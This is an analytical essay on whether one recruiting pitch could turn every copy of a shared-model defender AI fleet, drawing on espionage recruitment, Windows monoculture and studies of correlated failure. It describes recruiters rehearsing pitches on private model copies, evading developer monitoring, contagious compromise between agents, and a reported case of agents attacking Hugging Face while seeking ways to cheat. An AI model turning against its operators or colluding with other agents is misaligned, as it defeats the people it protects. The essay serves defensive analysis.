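# Whether one recruiting pitch could turn every copy of a defender AI, and how much model diversity would help

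## Recruiting people and recruiting copies of a model

A defender AI is an AI agent that an organisation deploys to protect people or systems, including against hostile AI. It may watch a network for intruders, screen payments, or check the work of other agents. An outsider can in principle turn it, as they could a human guard, by sending one or more messages that lead it to act for the sender and against the people it serves. In espionage, such an approach is called a pitch, and the term also fits here.

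Suppose a country's power companies rely on 1,000 defender AIs that all run on the same trained model. A hostile AI sends them arguments to recruit them, and one argument works on one agent. If the defenders were human guards, the recruiter would have to start almost from nothing with the second guard. Because these agents share a model, sending the same text to the other 999 may be enough.

### What copies have in common

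A language model, the kind of system behind most current AI agents, is in effect a very large formula. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The formula takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, until the answer or action is complete. Any number of agents can run on the same weights at once, and each is a copy of the model.

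Copies that receive exactly the same text compute the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences, but they can still give different answers. The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, a step known as sampling. If a reply that goes along with the recruiter has a 1% chance and a refusal has 99%, about one copy in a hundred goes along, and that copy might well refuse on a second run. An operator can switch the randomness off, so that the software always takes the most probable token. This prevents copies from complying by rare chance, but a pitch that makes compliance the most probable reply will then get it from every copy that reads the same text.

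In practice, copies of a model rarely read the same text, because each has its own instructions, memory, tools and message history. Together with the weights, these make up the copy's configuration. One copy might read the pitch after a week of routine meter readings, and another an hour after a warning about intruders. Pitching to a fleet that shares one set of weights is therefore more like approaching one person on a thousand different days than approaching a thousand people. How much these differences in context affect the response is an open question.

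### How intelligence services recruit a person

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the recruitment of human spies as a cycle of six steps. An officer first spots someone who might be able to supply what the service needs, then assesses whether that person really has the access and what might motivate them. Next, the officer builds a relationship and tries out small requests. The officer asks the person to become a spy only after this. The officer then trains and handles the new spy, and finally either passes the spy to a colleague or breaks off contact.

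For decades intelligence officers have used the acronym MICE for the motives they look for: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego (or sometimes excitement). Money is the best documented. A study of Americans caught spying, which Burkett cites, found that 47% of those active in its first 32 years, from 1947, said they did it for money. The share rose to 74% among spies exposed in the 1980s. Burkett still thinks MICE explains too little. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in need of cash, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 planning a single sale, for $50,000. Without threatening him, the KGB officer who received him said that Ames's safety was the KGB's only concern and that it could protect him only from people it knew about. Ames then wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

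Burkett's replacement is RASCLS, named for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in the 1980s: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is about to run out, act in line with what they have said, like those who resemble them, and copy what others do. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, took money from the CIA to spy for it in the 1950s, but Burkett writes that he also did it because his case officer strongly reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime.

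An appeal of that sort doesn't work on anyone else, so officers have to prepare again for each candidate, which is much of why the work is slow. The wartime Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, told its officers to learn a candidate's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching them, and to tailor the appeal to the person, for example by appealing to a priest on religious grounds. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* quotes a retired officer who used to pray with one of his spies, a devout man in a country that did not permit religion.

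A failed approach also hurts the recruiting side, though there is little hard evidence on how much. The wartime instructions told officers to sound people out with half-suggestions, let the other side make the first concrete proposals, and leave themselves a way out if refused. Such advice makes sense only if a refusal is dangerous. A person who has heard an open pitch knows who made it and what the service wants, and can report both. The officer may be breaking local law just by holding the meeting. Officers are also hard to replace. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) reports that, according to Western officials who spoke to the Financial Times, Russia turned to amateurs after European countries had expelled hundreds of its officers.

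Different people do not always need different pitches. RASCLS rests on the claim that people everywhere respond to the same six forms of influence, and one of Burkett's examples comes close to a standard pitch used on a fairly uniform group. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean interrogators got captured US Air Force officers to concede on record that life at home was not perfect, then had them expand on the concession and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to germ warfare. The method did not work on every prisoner, but it worked on enough of them to be useful as propaganda, which is roughly what one would expect of people with the same basic psychology and different histories.

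### Appeals to everyone at once

Intelligence services also skip the slow part of recruitment and address a whole population, as the CIA does openly. On 1 May 2025 it released two Mandarin-language videos inviting disgruntled Chinese officials to get in touch, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reported more than 5 million views on the first day. By March 2026 the campaign's videos had passed 100 million views on YouTube, including 82 million for two videos from the previous month, according to an online commentator's tallies relayed by The Washington Times (2026).

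View counts are a poor measure of recruitment. China blocks the main American platforms, so nobody knows how many of the viewers were officials with access to secrets. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese viewers thought the first videos unappealing. The CIA gives no count of recruits. In CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, an official said only that the earlier videos had "inspired new sources", which an agency in the middle of a campaign would probably say regardless. The target group was narrow from the start. When the CIA posted contact instructions in Chinese in 2024, its deputy director said in Bloomberg Government's *CIA Boosts China Recruiting Effort to Exploit Discontent With Xi* (2024) that plenty of people with access to information were already disaffected. A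 broadcast of this kind only has to reach officers who are already disloyal.

Russia's recruitment over Telegram, a messaging service, works on a similar principle with lower standards. For *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, reporters invented a 26-year-old Estonian and answered an advertisement for saboteurs in his name. The advertisement had run at least eight times in a year on a channel with 550,000 subscribers. An apparently live recruiter asked for the man's name, proof of identity and military experience before discussing tasks. Nobody has tied that particular Telegram account to an act of sabotage, although officials from four security agencies said the exchange closely resembled cases they knew. An Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and hardly any cost. Advertising removed the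 need to seek out candidates individually, but someone still had to assess them one at a time.

Such appeals win over a small share of people, but the exact share is impossible to know because no service publishes both how many people it reached and how many it recruited. The best count of recruits comes from Ukraine, where the security service said Russian services had drawn 365 minors into sabotage and terrorism in 2024–2026, according to Факты ICTV's *Поджоги, взрывчатка и диверсии* (2026). Minors made up 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380 in a country of tens of millions, though the count can include only those the authorities know about. By 30 November, 285 children had gone to the police with their parents to report attempts to recruit them, according to OBOZ.UA's *Россия вербует даже детей, которым еще нет 13 лет*.

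The people who accept vary widely. ICCT's *More of the Same* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, covers 172 perpetrators of 151 Russian-sponsored incidents in Europe and finds no typical perpetrator. They include teenagers, refugees in debt, football hooligans, and men who travelled in for a few hundred euros and left again. Forty-four had criminal records, and 26 were convinced supporters of the Kremlin. Money motivated nearly all of them, about nine in ten acted with at least one other person, and friends recruited friends. LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram* describes a Ukrainian case in which a man in Lviv who ran a Telegram channel about aviation allegedly enlisted 13 of his followers after Russian military intelligence had recruited him. Human failures are therefore not fully independent either, because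 poverty and friendship link some recruits, though not a whole population. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reported that Russian intelligence gives up competence and secrecy for scale, and that the authorities have reportedly stopped more attacks than have succeeded.

### Separate and shared failure

A recruiting pitch broadcast to many people works because people vary, and $300 is a lot of money to someone in the audience. Copies of a model don't vary in this way in their weights, which are identical.

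Suppose each of the 1,000 defender AIs has a 1% chance of turning when a pitch arrives. Sampling and differences in configuration may make each copy's chance independent of the others'. Or one pitch in a hundred may turn every copy while the other 99 turn none. In both cases, a pitch turns 10 agents on average.

| For one pitch to 1,000 agents at 1% each | Separate chances | One shared chance |
|---|---|---|
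| Average number turned | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none turns | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that more than 20 turn | about 1 in 670 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that 30 or more turn | about 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 |
| Average number turned, given that a particular agent has turned | about 11 | 1,000 |

If agents fail independently, the operator loses a few almost every time and can plan for it, much as a bank plans for some dishonest clerks. If they all fail together, the operator usually loses nothing and may mistake a long period without losses for safety. Which is worse depends on what the fleet guards. If the system can survive losing 30 agents but not all 1,000, shared failure is worse even though the average loss is the same.

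The bottom row bears most directly on the power companies, because there the pitch has already worked once. Real fleets presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. Write *p* for the chance that any one agent turns and *r* for the correlation between two agents, which is 0 when their failures are separate and 1 when they fully coincide. Once one agent has turned, the chance that another given agent turns to the same pitch is

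*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.1, that comes to 10.9%, or about 110 agents out of 1,000 on average. Even a modest correlation therefore makes the first success a serious warning. If a second copy in the same configuration refuses the same pitch, failure is not fully shared. Researchers can estimate how far it is shared by giving a model the same input many times.

All of this concerns a single pitch, but a recruiter can try again. If all copies fail together and each new pitch has an independent 1% chance of working, 69 pitches give slightly better than even odds of turning the whole fleet. A human intelligence service could hardly keep trying after 68 open refusals from the guards of one installation. Whether a hostile AI could depends on whether the agents that refuse also raise the alarm, and whether anyone acts on it. If copies fail separately, a successful pitch still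 leaves about 990 agents that have read it and could report it, whereas a pitch that works on every copy leaves no agent to report it.

People disagree about whether a fleet of defender AIs should use one model or several. Some argue that a single pitch would be enough to turn every copy of a model, because the copies share weights and whatever turned one would turn the others. There was a similar dispute earlier about computers that all ran the same software. Others think a uniform fleet is still the better defence, because an operator can test, harden and repair one model far more thoroughly than ten. Some doubt that the choice matters much, because they think models from different developers are now so alike that a mixed fleet would fail together anyway.

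## The case that one pitch is enough

The worry that one pitch could turn a whole fleet has a close precedent in computer security. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows and so had the same flaws, which meant a single attack could disable most of them. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to the market researcher IDC. The seven authors were security specialists, and their publisher was a trade group that had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the authors reached their conclusions independently.

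### Windows and the worms

The main evidence was a series of worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. NIMDA and Slammer had spread quickly between Windows machines. Geer and colleagues wrote that these worms "did not have to guess much" about their targets, because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities. NIMDA could exploit any of five vulnerabilities. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. The security firm mi2g put the damage from a third worm, SoBig, at nearly $30 billion, though such estimates are very rough.

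Spare machines do not help much against such an attack. A second, identical generator makes a hospital safer because generators that fail at random rarely fail on the same day. A second computer with the same flaw as the first gives no such protection if the worm can reach both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted different kinds of computer to be used.

They recommended that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications rivals needed to make compatible products, and to offer Office on other systems such as Linux, since customers who depended on Office could not easily leave Windows. They thought splitting Microsoft into two companies would only create two monopolies.

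A 50% cap would leave the power companies with at least 500 defender AIs on other models after a pitch had turned every copy of one model. Geer and colleagues thought such a cap would make the risk from monoculture moot. That seems too strong, because losing half of a country's defender AIs at once could still be a disaster, and a recruiter could send several pitches together, much as the makers of NIMDA exploited several software flaws at once.

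The worms are good evidence that one attack can spread through machines with a shared flaw. They are weaker evidence of how much diversity would have helped. Geer and colleagues also thought Windows was far too complex, and guessed that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. If they were right, the damage came from how easy Windows was to attack as well as how common it was.

Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake in 2003, after the report came out. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would include a form of code scrambling, and Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling makes machines that run the same product differ slightly inside, so an attack built for one often fails on another. Copies of a language model ordinarily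 have no such differences in their weights.

### The argument for defender AIs

Applied to defender AIs, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every defender AI in the fleet runs on the same weights. (Empirical, and easy to check.)
2. Copies that run on the same weights and read exactly the same text are equally likely to turn. (True by construction, apart from rounding differences.)
3. The differences between copies in instructions, memory, tools and history rarely change whether a pitch works. (Empirical.)
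4. At least one pitch exists that would turn a copy nearly every time. (Empirical.)
5. A recruiter can find that pitch before the defenders notice the search. (Empirical.)
6. The recruiter can get the pitch to most of the fleet before the operator stops it. (Empirical.)
7. So a recruiter who finds one good pitch can turn most of the fleet. (Follows from the rest.)

The argument still holds if the pitch fails on some copies. If it works on only 60% of them, because the others have better instructions or a recent warning in memory, the recruiter still gets about 600 agents out of 1,000. The argument depends mostly on the claim that differences in configuration rarely matter, which is where the comparison with Windows is least reliable. A flaw in Windows lets an attack into practically every unpatched machine, but an unpatched copy may still resist a pitch because of other parts of its configuration.

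### Why everyone might choose the same model

A country could end up with a uniform fleet even if nobody wanted one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that organisations can have good reason to choose the same algorithm even when they would all do better with separate methods. In their example, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it.

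Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's own evaluators put the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The vendor's algorithm puts that candidate first 85% of the time and last otherwise. These numbers are invented, but they give the same pattern as the paper's theorem.

| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that one of the firms does |
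|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 45.5% | 91% |
| One uses the algorithm | 55.3% with the algorithm, 40.3% without | 95.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. The algorithm raises the firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 45.5% to 55.3% if the other firm relies on its own evaluators, and from 40.3% to 42.5% if the other firm uses the algorithm too. Both firms therefore choose it, and both end up worse off than if neither had, because when the algorithm misses the outstanding candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second set of evaluators often notices someone the first set missed.

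Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must on average be better than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but in at least one other, sharing has no effect.

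The losses they calculated were small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality ranged from 0 to 1, each firm got about 0.551 from the shared algorithm and would have got 0.552 from separate evaluators. In another case the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

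The result involves no attacker, so it doesn't show whether a pitch would turn a fleet. It does suggest that the fleet could become uniform if each power company separately picks the model that looks most robust. The arithmetic also applies to two defender AIs that check the same visitor. If one alarm is enough to stop an intruder, separate checkers would catch 91% of intruders and a shared one 85%. If one mistake is enough to let the intruder in, separate checkers do worse, because both would be right only 49% of the time.

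Training costs also tend to limit model diversity. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expected a small number of similar models to power many agents because only well-funded developers can afford to train the best ones, though they noted that newer developers had recently produced competitive models more cheaply.

### Do systems with shared parts fail together?

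Someone who applies to ten employers that all screen applications with the same software may get ten rejections for a single mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates.

A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than they would by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, they would both fail the same person 1% of the time by chance. If they actually do so 5% of the time, the ratio is 5. If two defender AIs each have a 1% chance of turning and the correlation between them is 0.1, the ratio is 10.9.

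Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises the ratio by training simple classifiers on German credit contracts and US census data. Some sets of classifiers learned from the same records, and others from different records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though not in every run. Error rates stayed nearly the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

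Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on the same pretrained model failed together less than classifiers trained from scratch, though the authors had expected the opposite. They suspect the pretrained model's much broader data kept the classifiers from picking up the quirks of one small dataset. Among text classifiers, those trained without changing the shared weights failed together most, as expected. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as one that adjusted them all, so the proportion of shared weights is a poor predictor of how similar two systems' failures will be.

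These experiments are weak evidence about an attacker, because the failures were ordinary mistakes on ordinary records that nobody had picked to cause them. A recruiter looks for the rare input on which every copy fails, so a ratio near 1 on everyday inputs would not be very reassuring. The classifiers also did different tasks and each had some weights of its own, whereas copies of a defender AI share all their weights and often do the same job. Results for language-model agents are more relevant, but they also concern ordinary errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently.

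Surveys of AI safety have described this problem for language-model agents but haven't measured it. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, pointed out that many agents share the same or similar components because training is so expensive, so they may fail together. They asked whether giving each agent a different personality or set of ethical principles would be enough, and whether further training could make agents more diverse, but left both questions open. They also noted that similar agents may cooperate more easily.

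Hammond and colleagues added that models share much of their training data and may increasingly learn from one another's output. They suggested using different models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually. A gradual update at least limits a new weakness to part of the fleet at first. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse" among six ways one organisation's agents can fail, though they deliberately exclude hostile outsiders.

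### Rehearsal and reuse

An intelligence officer who tries to recruit a guard usually gets one attempt, and the guard remembers it. A recruiter of AIs may be able to practise on the target itself. If the developer has published the weights, as some do, the recruiter can download them and run a private copy. It can try a pitch, delete the conversation and start again with the same model, which won't remember the last attempt.

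Practice also lets the recruiter measure how well a pitch works. If it succeeds in 300 fresh sessions out of 300, the recruiter can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is above 99%. No intelligence service has comparable evidence about how a person will respond. If the recruiter practices on a private copy, the defenders also never see the refusals that might have warned them.

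Once the pitch works, it costs almost nothing to use again. If it costs *C* to develop and *c* to send, the average cost per agent in a fleet of *N* is

*C*/*N* + *c*.

Suppose that *C* is $100,000 and *c* is one cent. Reaching 1,000 copies would cost about $100,000, or $100 per copy, while preparing a separate approach of the same quality for each of 1,000 human guards would cost $100 million. The pitch also stays useful until the operator changes the model or its instructions. That can take a while, judging by the owners who had not repaired the Slammer flaw after six months.

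A private copy has the same weights as the target agents, but the recruiter may not know their instructions, memory and tools, so 300 successes in rehearsal could mean little against the real agents. The recruiter can try the pitch under hundreds of invented configurations and keep only the versions that work in all of them. How far this solves the problem is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the claim that differences in configuration rarely matter.

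Rehearsal is harder if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The recruiter then has to practise through the developer's service, where the developer can log each attempt, close the account and train the next version to refuse. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt works, and *d* the chance that the developer catches an attempt that fails. If one catch ends the effort, the chance that the recruiter finds a working pitch first is

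*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

With *s* at 1%, the recruiter has about a 50% chance of success if the developer catches 1% of failures, a 9% chance if it catches 10%, and a 2% chance if it catches half. Even fairly poor monitoring makes a large difference, provided that getting caught ends the effort. It doesn't if the recruiter can open another account under another name and continue.

Developers also miss some misuse of their models. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage. The group divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them. Rehearsing a pitch may be harder to disguise, since the recruiter eventually has to send the pitch itself. The recruiter could instead practise on a similar model with published weights and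 hope that the pitch also works on the defender.

### Sudden turns by large groups

So far the recruiter has had to send the pitch to every copy. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks that large groups of agents could turn suddenly without each receiving a separate message, and has in mind cases such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He argues that agents can be dangerous if something in a particular situation makes them misbehave, even if they don't secretly pursue the same bad goal everywhere, as the agents in many accounts of AI catastrophe do. Whatever makes one copy misbehave will probably make others misbehave too.

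He describes two ways this could happen. In the first, an idea or behavior spreads from agent to agent through their messages. Hammond and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine contacts. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every turned agent turned one more in each round, the number of turned agents would double each time, reaching 1,000 in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. The worms spread between Windows machines in a similar way.

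It is less clear that persuasion spreads like this in practice. Anderson cites a 2026 study that found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to limit for now, though he suspects that realistic ideas of this kind are hard to simulate. He also mentions work on subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out. In the Hugging Face case, the agents that found the others' message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading.

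The second route runs from the environment to the agents. Many agents may read the same website or work in the same code repository, and something there could turn every agent that comes across it. For example, a recruiter could place its pitch in a security bulletin that every power company's defender AIs check each morning. To stop this, the operator would have to control what the agents read. Cutting the links between them would not help, because no agent has to pass the pitch on.

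On either route, identical weights make it more likely that whatever turned one reader will turn the next. Anderson adds that the strength of the correlation depends on why the agents fail, which nobody yet knows in detail. He considers such failures less risky than secret coordination between agents, but thinks AI companies still underestimate them. Testing a model and finding no lasting hidden goal does not rule out these correlated failures. He advises always running the systems that monitor agents on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. If the monitor has the same weights as the defenders and reads the same messages, the pitch that turned them may well turn it too.

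## The case for keeping one well-defended model

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to run practically the same version of Windows and the same applications on all its new desktop computers, the kind of uniformity Geer and colleagues had warned against. Its information office wanted advice on the security risks, so Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, brought 18 speakers from industry and academia to a one-day workshop.

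They advised the Air Force to go ahead but to add other defences soon. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) sorts attacks into three classes by what they exploit. The last column of the table applies these classes to defender AIs.

| Class of attack | What it exploits | Effect of using one system everywhere | Example with defender AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
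| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can get one set-up right | An agent whose job is to read payment limits also has permission to change them |
| Technology | A flaw in the software itself | Hurts, because every machine has the flaw | A pitch works because of something in the weights |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Helps, because a mixed group offers more places to start | A turned agent vouches for an intruder and the other agents believe it |

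If every machine has its own set-up, at least one will almost certainly be wrong. The workshop's members favoured uniformity because they believed such mistakes were behind most successful attacks, but they had no data on this and suggested that the National Security Agency might have some. An enemy state has little reason to look for subtle flaws in Windows while badly set-up machines are easy to find, but the members expected it to start looking once the Air Force had fixed the set-ups.

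For that stage, Birman and Schneider (2009) recommended artificial diversity. Windows Vista, for example, rearranges each machine's memory so that an attack usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, they concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defence.

This is the most careful argument for uniformity to come out of the dispute over Windows, but it supports a uniform fleet of defender AIs less than it seems to. A pitch that works because of the model's weights is a technology attack, and Birman and Schneider thought a monoculture was worse against those attacks unless something made its members differ. Scrambling memory, a form of artificial diversity, would not stop a pitch, because a pitch works through what it means to the model. Schneider noted a similar limit in 2008: artificial diversity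 could not stop attacks that exploited the meaning of the messages a system accepts. Artificial diversity also works only with some probability, and when it does, the system crashes instead of being taken over. A defender AI that crashes whenever it reads a pitch is better than one that changes sides, but it still stops defending.

The advice on configuration carries over better to a fleet of mixed models. An operator can write one careful set of permissions for the whole fleet, and most of it would apply whichever model an agent runs on. Instructions are harder to share because two models may respond differently to the same wording. An operator with ten models may have to write and test ten versions.

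### Testing one model or several

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who wrote the 2003 report on Microsoft with six others, later came to agree with much of the case against it. In 2006 he was still saying that the danger had grown since the report, according to eWeek. But by December 2010 he thought the report's argument had three flaws. He wrote in *Software Monoculture* that it treats computers as more alike than they are, that it understates the cost of diversity, and that two operating systems offer little of the protection that hundreds of potato varieties gave South American farmers.

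Schneier's evidence for the first flaw was the Storm worm, which reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Computers that ran the same software had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. If differences in instructions and memory protected defender AIs equally well, a pitch might turn 10 copies out of 1,000. But Schneier also wanted experts to lock down a single system, as the Air Force's advisers did. An operator can't fully rely on both arguments, because locking down a single system removes some of the differences that limited Storm. It also makes rehearsal easier, since a recruiter who learns the standard configuration no longer has to guess at hundreds.

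Schneier's stronger argument is that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert staff. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had already objected that a company with two systems has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* had also objected that making an environment deliberately more complex would probably make human carelessness worse.

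Suppose an operator of defender AIs has 1,000 days for attack testing, and that spending them all on one model leaves a 5% chance of missing a pitch that would turn it. If every day of testing is equally productive, spending 500 days on each of two models leaves a 22% chance of missing such a pitch for each model. The chance of missing one for both models is 22% of 22%, or about 5%. Splitting the fleet evenly between two models therefore makes losing all of it no less likely, and raises the chance of losing at least half from 5% to 40%.

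The same holds for any number of models. Suppose a model that gets all the testing has a chance *m* of a miss. If *k* models split that testing equally, each has a chance *m*^(1/*k*) of a miss, and the chance that they all miss is still *m*. This assumes that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, which favors diversity.

The result depends on further testing continuing to find weaknesses. Suppose each model also has a 10% chance of a weakness that this kind of testing never finds. The chance of losing everything is then 14.5% with one model and about 9% with two, so the second model does help, although with two models the chance of losing at least half the fleet is about 51%. Developers also test their own models and hear from other customers, and that work does not shrink when one operator buys from two developers. The argument for concentrating on one model is strongest for an operator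 who has to find most of the weaknesses alone and would keep finding them with more time.

### Shared warnings and shared repairs

Identical copies can also learn from attacks on one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) proposed that many copies of a program should monitor themselves for faults and attacks, and that any copy that finds one should alert the rest. They calculated that 15,000 copies of Apache, a popular web server, could together monitor it for new faults with each copy running 6% slower. In a small community, each copy would have to do more of the monitoring.

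If one copy in a fleet of defender AIs refuses a pitch and reports it, the operator could add a warning to the instructions of all the others within minutes. This works only if a copy refuses and the warning reaches the others before the pitch does. If each copy that reads the pitch has a 1% chance of refusing and reporting it, an average of about 99 copies will turn before the first report. If the recruiter sends the pitch to all 1,000 copies at once, the warning will come too late for any of them. Unlike a program that crashes, a turned copy may give no obvious sign, so monitoring from outside the fleet could help by catching what the copies miss.

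Only a uniform fleet can protect every copy with one change to the weights. Both kinds of fleet can share warnings, because a warning is text that any model can read. A mixed fleet may even get warnings sooner, if one of its models resists a pitch that turns the others.

Retraining the model to refuse the pitch takes longer than a warning does, because the developer has to collect examples of the pitch, train on them, and check that the new version has not lost skills or picked up new weaknesses. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then switch every customer to the new version at once. Customers who run their own copies of the weights each have to install the update, and some may be as slow as the owners who left the Slammer flaw open. Hammond and colleagues also advise introducing updates gradually, but a gradual repair leaves part of the fleet exposed for longer.

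With ten models, up to ten developers may have to do this work, although only for the models on which the pitch succeeds. Some may be slow or uninterested. Meanwhile, an operator could move the affected agents to a model on which the pitch failed, which isn't possible with a uniform fleet.

The value of a repair also depends on how many rewordings of the pitch it blocks. Suppose a recruiter has 100 working versions in reserve. Seven repairs leave fewer than one on average if each blocks half of the remaining versions, but about 93 if each blocks only 1%. A filter that looks for the exact text is likely to be close to the 1% case, because any language model can reword a message. Retraining could do better if the model learns what is wrong with the request and not just its wording. How much better it does on persuasive messages is an empirical question, so the claim that one repair protects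 the whole fleet is weak until someone has tested the repaired model on versions it did not see in training.

### What a mixed fleet costs

Businesses mostly decided whether to standardise on Windows based on cost. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, argued that the savings from standardising can outweigh the risks of a monoculture, and three years later eWeek found companies still betting that diversification would cost more than it returned. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a column with a reply, Dave Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which standardise their aircraft to save on purchase, operation and maintenance rather than buying as many types as they can in case a design defect grounds one.

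Geer answered that monocultures also become more expensive to maintain. A field with a single crop needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance, and he thought that computing monocultures needed the labour of system administrators in the same way. The companies' bet is also weak evidence of what is best for a country, because each company kept its own savings while much of the damage from a worm fell on others.

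Replacing some copies of the best AI model with other models can make a fleet less capable. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on questions with checkable answers. On 63 hard programming problems, the best of 18 leading models solved 82.5%, and the average was 45%. If an operator switched half of a fleet from the best model to an average one, the fleet would solve about 64% of such problems.

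A sensible operator would choose the second model carefully, though. On a difficult multiple-choice test, Chen could assemble a group of six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. A second or third model may therefore be only a few points less able than the best, while a tenth would probably be much further behind. These scores measure how well the models answer questions, and the model that answers best may not be the hardest to turn.

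The price of running the models matters less than one might expect. The table shows Chen's list prices of 19 June 2026 for four models, and the daily cost of an agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million each day.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | One agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $75 |
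| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | about $5 |

A fleet of 1,000 agents that all used Claude Opus 4.8 would cost $75,000 a day. Dividing the agents equally among the four models would reduce this to about $48,000. The cost would rise only if several models worked on the same task. Having all four handle every agent's work would cost about $192,000 a day. However, Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) relays a warning that a badly chosen small model can turn out expensive despite a lower price per token, because smaller models may take longer to do the same work.

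Voting also adds delay, because a vote among four models has to wait for the slowest of them. An agent that runs on one model avoids that wait, even if other agents in the fleet run on different models. TeckNexus' *Running Three AI Models Instead of One Won't Save You as Often* attributes to Chen's study the idea that added delay, governance work and integration are a "shadow price" of combining models. Chen measured none of these, and uses the term to mean how much accuracy one more dollar of spending on models would buy.

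Adding another model to a defender AI takes much more work than connecting to it. Connecting has become easy. In Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), a reporter got a DeepSeek model working in under 30 seconds through a router, a service that passes each request to one of many models. OpenRouter, the best known of these services, offered 400 models in May 2026. After connecting, the operator still has to write instructions for the new model, test it with attacks, find out how it uses its tools, and repeat much of this whenever the developer changes it.

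A router can also bring back the problem that the extra models were supposed to solve. If a hostile AI controlled the router, it could change what every agent reads and what every model sends back, even with ten different models behind it. Schneider gave the Air Force a similar warning about software that lets many servers share one physical machine, because an attacker who takes over that software controls all the servers.

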